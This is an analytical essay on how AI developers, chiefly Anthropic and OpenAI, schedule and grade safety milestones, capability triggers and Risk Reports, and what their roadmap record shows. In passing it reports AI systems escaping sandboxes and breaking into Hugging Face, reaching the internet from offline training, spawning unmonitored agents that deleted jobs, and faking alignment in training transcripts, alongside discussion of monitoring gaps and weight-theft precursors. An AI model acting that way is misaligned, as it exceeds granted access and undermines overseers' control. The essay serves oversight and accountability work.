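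An estimate of 1.9 is very close to the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side of it. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public evidence that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted assessment. METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this judgement 16 weeks after that date, slightly longer than the recent doubling time.

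Other outsiders had even less chance of noticing. thezvi points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when analysts include internal models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the trigger has been met.

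Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and it revised the wording in April and July. The July version clarified that steady overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because the trend could continue. This makes sense for a measure of runaway progress. But at a company short of computing power, AI could take over much of the research without passing the second test, even though people would already have trouble overseeing the work.

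Crossing the threshold has modest direct consequences. The company must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It must delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, and include security at about RAND's SL4. Nobody can build that level of security quickly, so the threshold leaves no time to prepare it.

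### Combining dates and triggers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with triggers for what happens in between. Each report covers the company's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a new model the day after the cutoff and the next report comes six months after the last, outsiders could wait about seven months to read about the model's risks. At the recent pace, AI capability could double twice in that time.

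Off-cycle updates are meant to shorten the wait. Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The 30 days start with that determination, not with the model's first use, so the update is delayed if Anthropic is slow or reluctant to make it. Even a prompt update shortens only the review interval in the formula and leaves the time needed to build the safeguard unchanged.

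OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. It then gives the model to employees for practical work, and finally releases it to the public.

This arrangement solves the timing problem for risks that begin with wider use, because the company reviews the model before widening its use. If a safeguard isn't ready, the company delays the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a review before staff use doesn't protect against a model that does harm during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

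OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to capability triggers. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the article was published.

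This is a good example of a trigger working on preliminary evidence, although the company was also under pressure to act after the Hugging Face break-in. It also shows how the lack of a margin can cause delays. The safeguards for a Critical model were not ready, so many training and testing jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

In the next pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot through the web. The company had reduced its models' possible connections to the internet after July but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. AI agents that OpenAI assigned to attack its own systems found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks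 internet access over security risks*.

A checkpoint triggered by an incident is hard to dispute, because everyone can see that a safeguard has failed. It also tests the real system rather than a model of it. But it comes after the failure, and a company can't count on the first escape being as harmless as this one. OpenAI also didn't set a clear condition for the next step. It resumed training without live internet access and plans to continue that way until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

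Anthropic has since combined a date with a condition without waiting for an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would postpone the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January, and for longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when security is good enough. It does accept that the delay happened, because the company also disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

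Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Two weeks gives testers time to look for problems but leaves engineers little time to fix them. The longer wait would allow time for safeguards that take two or three months.

### Early warnings and staged safety cases

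In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that standards bodies draw up a list of precursory capabilities, the components from which a dangerous ability develops. He wants companies to look for these components before the full ability emerges. For example, before a model could steal its own weights, it would need to find the right server, obtain a password and move very large files unnoticed. Testers could measure each of these skills separately.

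Pistillo also cites a useful test from the UK government, which is whether several observers with the same information would agree that a model had met a threshold. A threshold based on whether a model can obtain a password should pass this test easily, but Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress probably does not.

An early warning will often be a false alarm. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards on a model that could copy itself and survive independently. In 2024 the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. It made the threshold a checkpoint where staff run more tests and speed up their preparations. This is a sensible way to use an early sign, though critics could see it as a retreat. If a trigger is set a factor of 10 or 20 below the danger level, the first response has to be cheap enough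 that the company doesn't mind responding too soon. The company can order parts with long lead times and finish a design, then leave the expensive measures for a later trigger.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible, but it does not set any. One possible measure, which the company publishes, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share has been 26% since August, and Claude has contributed to more than 90% of the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A trigger at 50% might not be early enough. METR estimated that progress had nearly doubled while the share was probably still far below that level, because most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A company that wants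 an early warning would have to measure this assistance as well as the work AI leads.

That is difficult to do with surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and asked for more leading indicators.

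Pistillo also proposes that companies make a safety case at several milestones in a model's development and use, and choose safeguards according to how convincing the case is. The argument will change as models improve. Anthropic expects that a safety case about sabotage can at first rely mainly on what the model is unable to do. Later it will need evidence from monitoring, limits on the model's access and tests of its tendencies. A company that reviews only its current argument may find that the argument has failed before the evidence for the next one exists.

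More safety cases also mean more documents that a company can write to suit itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report requirement that an unwilling developer couldn't easily game. Outside reviewers can help, but they need time and access at every stage.

A company can specify in advance when its safety case will expire. Suppose it argues that its model is safe for staff to use because the model can't break out of a hardened test network. Once that argument fails, a replacement would need a monitoring system that takes six months to build. If the company tests monthly, it needs seven months' warning, which is two doublings if the model's ability to escape doubles every 3.5 months. The company should therefore start building the monitoring system when the model reaches a quarter of the ability needed to escape, while the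 original safety case still holds.

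## What makes a milestone testable, and what should follow a miss

Whether a review starts on a date or at a capability threshold, the reviewers first have to agree on whether the company met its milestone. They will argue less if the company specifies in advance the result, the test that will show it, the date or condition, who is responsible for the milestone, how confident the company is of meeting it, and who will judge whether it was met.

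### Rewriting a vague goal

Suppose a developer promises to "improve model security by 2028". One new lock on a server room would satisfy this, and the deadline could be either the start or the end of 2028. Staff can make the goal more precise in steps, asking at each one what two strangers with the same evidence could still dispute. The details below are invented.

| Part added | Wording | What is still open |
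|---|---|---|
| Result | Outside attackers can't copy the weights of our most capable model | Which attackers, and how anyone would know |
| Test | Eight professional attackers, two of them with staff passes, spend 60 working days trying to copy a dummy file that sits behind the same protections as the weights, and fail | When the test has to happen |
| Date or condition | The test ends by 31 December 2027, or before staff start using any model that completes 160-hour tasks half the time, if that comes sooner | Who has to get it done |
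| Owner | The head of security answers for the result and controls the budget for it | Whether the company expects to succeed |
| Confidence | 60% in January 2027, with a new figure every quarter | Who decides whether the attackers failed |
| Judge | A security firm that the board hires, and that does no other work for the company, publishes a pass or a fail within 30 days | Mainly what counts as a partial success |

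To settle the last point, staff can imagine awkward results. The attackers might copy 5% of the file, or guards might catch them on day 40. The company could decide beforehand that copying more than 1% counts as a fail, and that attackers who get caught may try another route.

A milestone's owner needs control of the budget as well as responsibility for the result. Jan Leike was jointly responsible for OpenAI's superintelligence goal, but other executives decided how many chips his team got.

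If a company states how confident it is of meeting a milestone, the board can act when that figure falls from 60% to 30% in June, without waiting for December. Outsiders can also use the numbers to check the company's record. A company that gives ten unrelated goals a 70% chance each should miss about three, and would meet all ten only about 3% of the time. If it does meet all ten, it probably understated its chances.

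One of Anthropic's roadmap goals from February 2026 has most of these parts. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished or changed, gives the full wording. The goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic would test this by reporting whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

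Anthropic judged the result itself and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. With a margin that wide, independent judges would probably agree that the system was better. If it had won only 14, they could have disagreed about what "in aggregate" meant. An outside judge might also have asked why the comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons, when the goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

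Anthropic's main security goal is harder to judge. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements by July 2027, which one reader might take to mean 60% and another 90%. It has a good reason to keep some of the list secret from attackers, but stating a percentage would help them very little.

### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

A goal can be easy to test and still be the wrong goal. Holden Karnofsky thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. To illustrate the first two qualities, he says he runs a faster race when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. A goal is robustly beneficial if the company would still be glad to have pursued it after circumstances changed.

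When Anthropic's staff wrote the roadmap, they asked who would have to take part in each goal and whether those people thought it was feasible. They also asked in what situations the company might regret making the promise.

Karnofsky cites Anthropic's earlier push to protect its model weights as an example of a goal that may fail the third test. Staff put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, which makes very large files slow to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

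The objection to choosing goals by what is achievable is that a company can meet them all and still be unsafe. Anthropic describes its recommendations for the industry as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that anything less from Anthropic is therefore insufficient by the company's own account.

Karnofsky favors keeping two lists, one of what safety requires and one of what staff should work on. The old policy used a single set of requirements for both. He thinks that with separate lists, the company doesn't have to lower its safety requirements because they are hard to meet, and staff get a plan they can carry out. thezvi accepts that the lists can differ, but expects a company to try very hard to do at least what it wants the law to require of everyone.

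Two lists answer the objection only if the company keeps reporting the gaps between them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly does this by requiring each Risk Report to discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. But the company doesn't have to say when it will close a gap or what is stopping it. The company could give a reason for each unmet requirement: the research doesn't exist yet, a government would have to help, or the company has chosen to spend the money elsewhere. Outsiders would probably learn the most from the last reason, which is also the one companies would least like to publish.

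### Meeting the letter of a goal

Once a goal has a precise test, people can aim to pass the test rather than achieve the goal. Karnofsky expects this particularly when staff think a safeguard is unreasonable, because they may work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Suppose a company has to complete 40 of 50 security improvements. Its engineers can skip the ten hardest, and an attacker may need only one of the gaps that remain. The company can prevent this by specifying which improvements are mandatory.

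Teams can also choose goals that are easy to measure. A company can count how many employees have finished a security course, but that doesn't show how many would give their password to a stranger on the phone. The company would learn more by hiring someone to call employees and ask for their passwords.

Measuring a likely side effect can expose some kinds of gaming. For example, a team could meet a target for blocking jailbreaks by making the model refuse almost everything, so the company should also set a limit on how many harmless requests the model refuses.

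Random checks help as well. Suppose the company reports finishing 45 of its 50 improvements, but ten of the 45 don't work. A reviewer who picks ten of the 45 at random and tests them properly has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that doesn't work. The reviewer has to choose them, since the company would naturally offer its best examples.

### Research that nobody can schedule

Some of the most important safety work depends on discoveries, which nobody can promise by a set date. Anthropic warned that its jailbreak-finding goal was a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. A fixed deadline for a breakthrough could also push researchers towards minor topics with predictable results, or tempt them to declare success too soon.

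This is a good argument against setting a date for the discovery, but a company can still schedule the experiments and the decisions that follow them, and set the conditions for stopping. Anthropic did this for a project on how its staff would work under extreme security. The first phase was to produce a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The company would then decide on next steps within two weeks, and it said it might give the project a lower priority after seeing the results.

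If a milestone accepts an explanation in place of action, a company can meet it by deciding to do nothing and saying why. For example, Anthropic aims to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. It would miss this goal only if it published neither by then. Such goals are reasonable at the start of a project, when nobody knows whether the idea is any good, but a roadmap made up entirely of them would never commit the company to making anything safer.

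A stopping rule makes a research milestone harder to satisfy with paperwork. Suppose researchers are developing a method to detect whether a model is hiding its aims. By a set date, colleagues train ten models with a hidden aim and ten without, and don't tell the researchers which are which. The project stops unless the method catches at least eight of the ten with hidden aims and wrongly flags at most one of the others. A method that catches 90% of models with hidden aims would catch at least eight about 93% of the time, while one that catches half would do so only about 5% of the time. The result therefore gives the company good evidence about whether to continue, even though it couldn't have known beforehand that the method would work.

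One limit of the experiment is that models deliberately trained to hide something may be easier to catch than models that learned to do so by themselves. A poor result should lead to a review before the company closes the project, because some good ideas start slowly. The strict quota in the library experiment by Burger and colleagues would have excluded eight students who fell behind but later finished.

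### Choosing a response to a miss

The right response to a miss depends on why it happened, how much slack remains and whether a model already needs the missing safeguard.

| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The work is late, but the plan still has slack | A public explanation and a new forecast |
| The same milestone slips again, or people dispute the cause | An outside review |
| The team lacked staff, money or computing power | The company moves resources from other work |
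| A model needs the safeguard now | The company halts the release, or the training if the danger arises there |

Having to give an explanation can influence people before anything goes wrong, even though explaining takes little effort. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later discussed changing those safeguards, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

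The weakness of explanations is that the company writes them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. Some tests, for example, lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company was unusually open about these lapses, but it also decided for itself that each posed minimal risk.

An outside reviewer could judge whether a company's explanation for missing a goal is sound. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers procedures, not substantive outcomes, so the reviewer can confirm that the company reported a missed goal without assessing its explanation. The company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a fuller review of any Risk Report, and those reports have to discuss missed goals. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic,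 and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

Moving resources to a team that misses a milestone helps only if a shortage of something, such as engineers or chips, caused the delay. A company could agree in advance that if a safety team misses a milestone for lack of computing power, 5% of the computing power for new models goes to that team until it catches up. The product teams would then have a reason to want the milestone met on time.

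A halt is the most disruptive response, and a company has to be able to carry it out. thezvi worries that Anthropic won't keep the practical ability to pause now that it no longer promises to do so, and also objects that the policy has no gate a model must pass before release. Williams and Freund suggest a gate that would be fairly easy to adopt, which is to require board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Directors could still approve a dangerous release, but their approval would be on record.

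### Firm and soft commitments

Developers and their critics disagree about how firmly a company should bind itself to its milestones. A firm commitment states what the company must do if it falls short, such as stopping work on a model, while a soft commitment is a public goal with no fixed penalty for missing it.

Karnofsky defends soft goals. He expects a missed goal to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models, but he thinks the old policy motivated people mostly because everybody in the company knew its leaders supported the goals. He also thinks that firm promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong actions, and that severe penalties pressure staff to conclude that all is well.

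Critics reply that a goal without consequences doesn't bind anyone. thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argues that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough is at stake. Williams and Freund compare Anthropic judging its own goals to a student grading their own homework.

Even so, they prefer the new arrangement to a firm promise that Anthropic would not keep. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards its old policy required, it could pause and fall behind its competitors. It could use an escape clause in the policy, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which they consider the best option. They still see a loss, because releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have attracted a lot of public attention, and they don't expect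 the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release.

Corporate climate targets provide some evidence on whether embarrassment is enough of a consequence for a miss. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 had not disclosed the outcome by 2021. Some of the 320 had switched to tougher targets with later dates, but of those with a target for total emissions, 63% would have missed it.

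The press reported on only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found that failing brought no significant penalty in share prices, media tone or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved both media tone and ratings. All three companies in the news had admitted the failure in their own reports. For two, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the headline mentioned the failure, and their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over the following days. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a company can suffer more for admitting a miss than for hiding it.

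These results weaken the case for relying on public embarrassment. AI developers are easier to watch, though, because there are only a few of them and people such as thezvi read their policies almost line by line. The study also didn't measure pressure inside companies, which is a large part of Karnofsky's argument. Defenders of soft goals can also point out that 61% of the companies met their targets without facing any obvious penalty for failure, but nobody knows how many would have cut their emissions that far anyway.

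Harsher penalties for missed targets can also encourage companies to hide their misses. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Suppose a company loses 10 units of reputation by admitting a miss, and outsiders discover one in five hidden misses. Hiding the miss then does less damage on average, unless the company would lose more than 50 units if it were discovered. Raising the penalty for an honest miss strengthens the incentive to hide it, whereas an independent judge who publishes every result makes hiding much harder.

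A company can combine the two approaches by making firm commitments only about what it controls. It can promise to run the attack test by December, have an outside firm judge it, and publish the result. It can't promise that the attackers will fail, so that part stays a soft goal. If they succeeded, the company would miss the goal without breaking its word, and the published result would show the miss.

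A firm halt is easier to defend when it is narrow, such as a promise not to release a particular model until the judge has reported. Karnofsky's objection to binding pauses is strongest when a company might have to stop for years while its competitors carry on, and much weaker when the wait is 30 days. Critics would probably still want a rule for what happens if the judge reports a fail. The company could at least require its board to vote on the release and publish its reasons.

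### Changing a milestone openly

Some milestones should change, because staff learn that another project matters more or that the original test was a poor one. Outsiders need a way to distinguish these changes from excuses. Four rules would help:

1. The company announces the change before the milestone falls due.
2. It gives a specific reason.
3. It keeps the old wording, date and confidence level beside the new ones.
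4. It states what the change does to the end target.

The first rule needs a minimum notice period, as a change to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard shows. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and it activated the standard later that month. It logged the change publicly and kept the earlier version available, but it described the revision as minor, and outsiders had little time to object. Under the fourth rule, Anthropic would have had to say plainly that the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who set out to steal the weights. A company could require at least one scheduled checkpoint between the announcement of a change and the original due date, and count any change announced later than that as a miss.

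Reasons for missing a milestone are hard to judge because a failing team can nearly always find a better use for its time. Karnofsky's question about when the company might regret a promise helps with this. If staff write down their answers when they set the milestone, outsiders can later see whether the company foresaw its reason or found it after falling behind. Unforeseen reasons can still be good, but they deserve more scrutiny.

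The company should state the effect on the end target as a number where possible. A notice might read: "We are moving the attack test from 31 December 2027 to 31 March 2028 because the dummy file is not ready. This uses three of the five months of slack before our 2029 target." If the company moves the date again, it should still measure the delay from December 2027, as the Nunn-McCurdy rule measures cost growth from original estimates.

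Someone other than a milestone's owner should approve changes to it. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the policy doesn't require this for changes to the roadmap's goals. The board needn't vote on every small correction, but it should approve any change that delays the end target or weakens a test. If a company deletes a milestone without a notice, outsiders should count it as missed, so that the company gains nothing by deleting it.

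## What developers' schedules show so far

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the fullest public record of how a developer's safety milestones turn out. The company set its first goals in February 2026. It logs each change and archives the old wording, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. It has set twelve dated goals, counting two security projects separately, and has closed seven. It judged that it had met six of those, and it retired the other after partly meeting it.

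### The roadmap, goal by goal

| Goal | First due date | Changes | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two launched, announced on 2 April | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March | Anthropic |
| Secure research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly" met, with little work on physical security | Anthropic |
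| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | 30 September 2026 | Renamed on completion | Met on time | Anthropic |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Partly met, retired on 19 October | Anthropic |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October | Anthropic, using outsiders' entries for comparison |
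| Propose rules for embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | |
| Propose policy on the pace of AI, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open | |

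The first goal was easy to meet because it required only one project. Anthropic chose a small-scale simulation of how its staff would work under extreme security, and a way to prove which model produced a given output. It passed over candidates including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a study of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it.

The simulation is the only goal whose date has moved. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free people for its broad security goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a company-wide push that began in early April, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

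In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Staff then built prototype environments and ran real workloads in them to see how much isolation would reduce productivity. By October the company had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. As an interim milestone should, the project seems to have replaced a guess with evidence while there was still time to use it. But although buildings are among the slowest things to change, staff did little work on the physical security controls in the original plan.

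The second project guards against someone secretly altering a model after training. Its prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights and already runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models. While building it, engineers began signing all internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

The data retention report covered how long Anthropic should keep customers' data to detect misuse. The company finished it three days early, and had six weeks to set a follow-up goal or announce that it wouldn't. It decided not to set one, saying that other internal processes would advance the work. That satisfied the goal's detailed wording, although its summary had promised new goals. The report is internal, so outsiders can't judge whether it was as comprehensive as promised.

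Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework toward the policy goal. The document is dated June 2026, so the work was probably on time, although the company announced it a week late. The framework proposes that governments make developers test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators and report incidents (Anthropic, 2026). Whether these proposals are as "ambitious" as Anthropic promised is a matter of opinion. By October the company thought that governments might also need to control the pace of AI development, which the framework did not cover, and it set a new goal to work on that.

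The jailbreak goal has the strongest evidence behind it. Anthropic's automated system needed 24 to 48 hours to match or beat bug bounty entries that had taken people weeks or months. This doesn't show that the system can beat the best outsiders, because the company did not compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from the company's August report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

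### The alignment goal

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the document up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess whether its models follow it. The assessments had to use interpretability, meaning methods for examining a model's internal workings. Staff also had to test the assessments thoroughly, probably on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

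In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public document. It had promised to update it within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now promised to do so within 90 days of putting a model trained on the new version into use. If the company revised the document in January and began using such a model in May, the public would see the new version by April under the old wording and by August under the new wording. Anthropic called this a clarification. The change has a rationale, since the public document now has to match the models in use, but it also gives the company more time.

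In October, Anthropic reported that it had kept the document current and made interpretability a regular part of its assessments. It had not tested those assessments as extensively as it intended. In February, it had expressed moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest of the assessment work, including the testing that fell short.

Anthropic also stopped the routine check of its training data because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the reviews were good or that the new check was weak. When Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments in April, it found problems in more than 10% of them, and it admits that some flawed ones still get through. thezvi describes a filter that let transcripts of a model pretending to be aligned into the training data for several generations of models. The check might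 not have covered those transcripts, since it sampled only data from the later stages of training. Anthropic could have measured how good the check was by planting known faults in the data and counting how many the check caught.

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due. If a company must announce changes before the due date, this was a miss. The company says it wants to think more about which goals are most effective for alignment, which is reasonable in a field where nobody is sure what to measure. But its roadmap now has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy and none for alignment, only a promise to keep the public constitution up to date.

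### What the record can show

Anthropic met three of the seven closed goals in full by their original dates: the data retention report, the output prototype and the jailbreak system. It announced two more slightly late, the project launch by a day and the policy roadmap by a week. It mostly met another after a long extension, and retired one. Before closing these seven, it had changed the date of one and the wording of another. It has since added to a goal that is still open. The company has not called any of these results a miss.

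Seven goals are too few to show how reliable the company's schedule is. If every goal had the same independent chance of success, six successes out of seven would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to over 99%. If only the three goals met in full and on time count as successes, the range is about 10% to 82%. The estimate therefore depends about as much on how strictly the goals are graded as on chance. The goals also differ so much in difficulty that an average would not mean much.

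Anthropic was "highly confident" about launching the projects and writing the report, and had "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak system. All three succeeded, but Anthropic gave no percentages, so nobody can tell whether its confidence was well judged or too low.

No outsider has graded the goals in Anthropic's roadmap, though METR's review of the company's February Risk Report shows what outside review can add. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic's roadmap grades could likewise be correct but inadequately supported.

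Self-grading doesn't always favour the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, it also retroactively raised its rating for February and voluntarily disclosed several embarrassing mistakes. A company willing to do that is less likely to be hiding an outright failure on its roadmap. It could still grade itself generously in borderline cases, such as the secure environment and the alignment goal.

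The goals Anthropic met were mostly outputs, partly because outputs come first in any plan. It launched projects, wrote a report, published a framework and built two prototypes. Only the jailbreak goal required a measured result against a benchmark, and that result shows how well Anthropic can find weaknesses, not how many remain after engineers try to fix them. The record so far is therefore evidence that Anthropic can organise safety work, but much weaker evidence that its safeguards will hold.

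### The goals still open

Three goals from Anthropic's original roadmap remain open, and they would change the company's actual protections more than most of the goals it has closed. The first, due on 1 January 2027, is a system that investigates suspected attacks with little or no human help, beginning with cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.

The second, due the same day, is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development and AI that searches them for security threats, suspicious insiders and misbehaving models. According to thezvi's account of the August report, monitoring was still incomplete. One monitor read the models' reasoning and outputs for most internal users, and another sampled a quarter of the potentially risky actions in the most common coding tools. Anthropic sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic that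 showed signs of tool use, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Gaps in monitoring had already caused trouble. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started more unmonitored agents in a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed only because the agents deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Whether it meets the goal in January will depend on which activities it considers critical.

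The third is the broad security goal, due on 1 July 2027. The April push has already contributed to it by reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data, and by blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default. By early summer most teams had met the strict criteria for returning to their normal work. But during the push Anthropic overlooked the environments in which outside companies test Claude, and the models got into real computer systems from those environments. In October Anthropic made the goal harder than it was in February by adding goals for platform security and the physical security of its data centres.

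The two policy goals were new in October, and the latest entries in Anthropic's log are from 19 October. To meet the goal due on 15 December, Anthropic only has to publish a proposal explaining how governments could help independent evaluators work inside AI companies, including who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and how they would stay independent.

### Automated research may come before the security

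Anthropic's roadmap says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its broad security goal is due on 1 July 2027. If its AI could do this by January 2027, the company would have such a model for six months before the security deadline. If AI capability kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would more than triple over those six months.

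Anthropic says it expects to have accomplished "most of" its goals by the time it reaches automated research. It names the security projects, the jailbreak system, automated investigations, the policy roadmap, internal monitoring and alignment audits, but not the broad security goal. Its scaling policy also leaves that goal out of the plan for the same threshold. Neither document gives a reason, but since both omit the goal, the omission is probably deliberate, and the company seems prepared to reach automated research before it has finished the security work.

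Anthropic can defend the July date, which is for completing a strong majority of the improvements, many of which should be in place long before. "Plausible" also describes the early end of a forecast, and a company can't have everything ready for the earliest date it can imagine. Anthropic has also moved people to work on the goal twice, first in the April push and then by postponing the secure environment.

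Anthropic's own observation that security depends on the weakest link weakens this defence. If so, completing three-quarters of the list by January might provide much less than three-quarters of the protection. Even finishing the list might not be enough, because Anthropic's goal isn't tied to any of RAND's security levels, although the company recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at this threshold. thezvi notes that in August the weights were still protected to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover attacks by states.

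The gap has probably become more serious since February. The August Risk Report said that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic later said in its share prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently. But the roadmap's passage on automated research was the same in October as in May, and still listed measures for upholding the constitution, a goal the company had just retired. The July 2027 date has not changed either. Chief executive Dario Amodei has decided to delay training the next flagship model until at least January. That gives the security team more time only if the dangerous ability arrives with that model rather than with one Anthropic already has.

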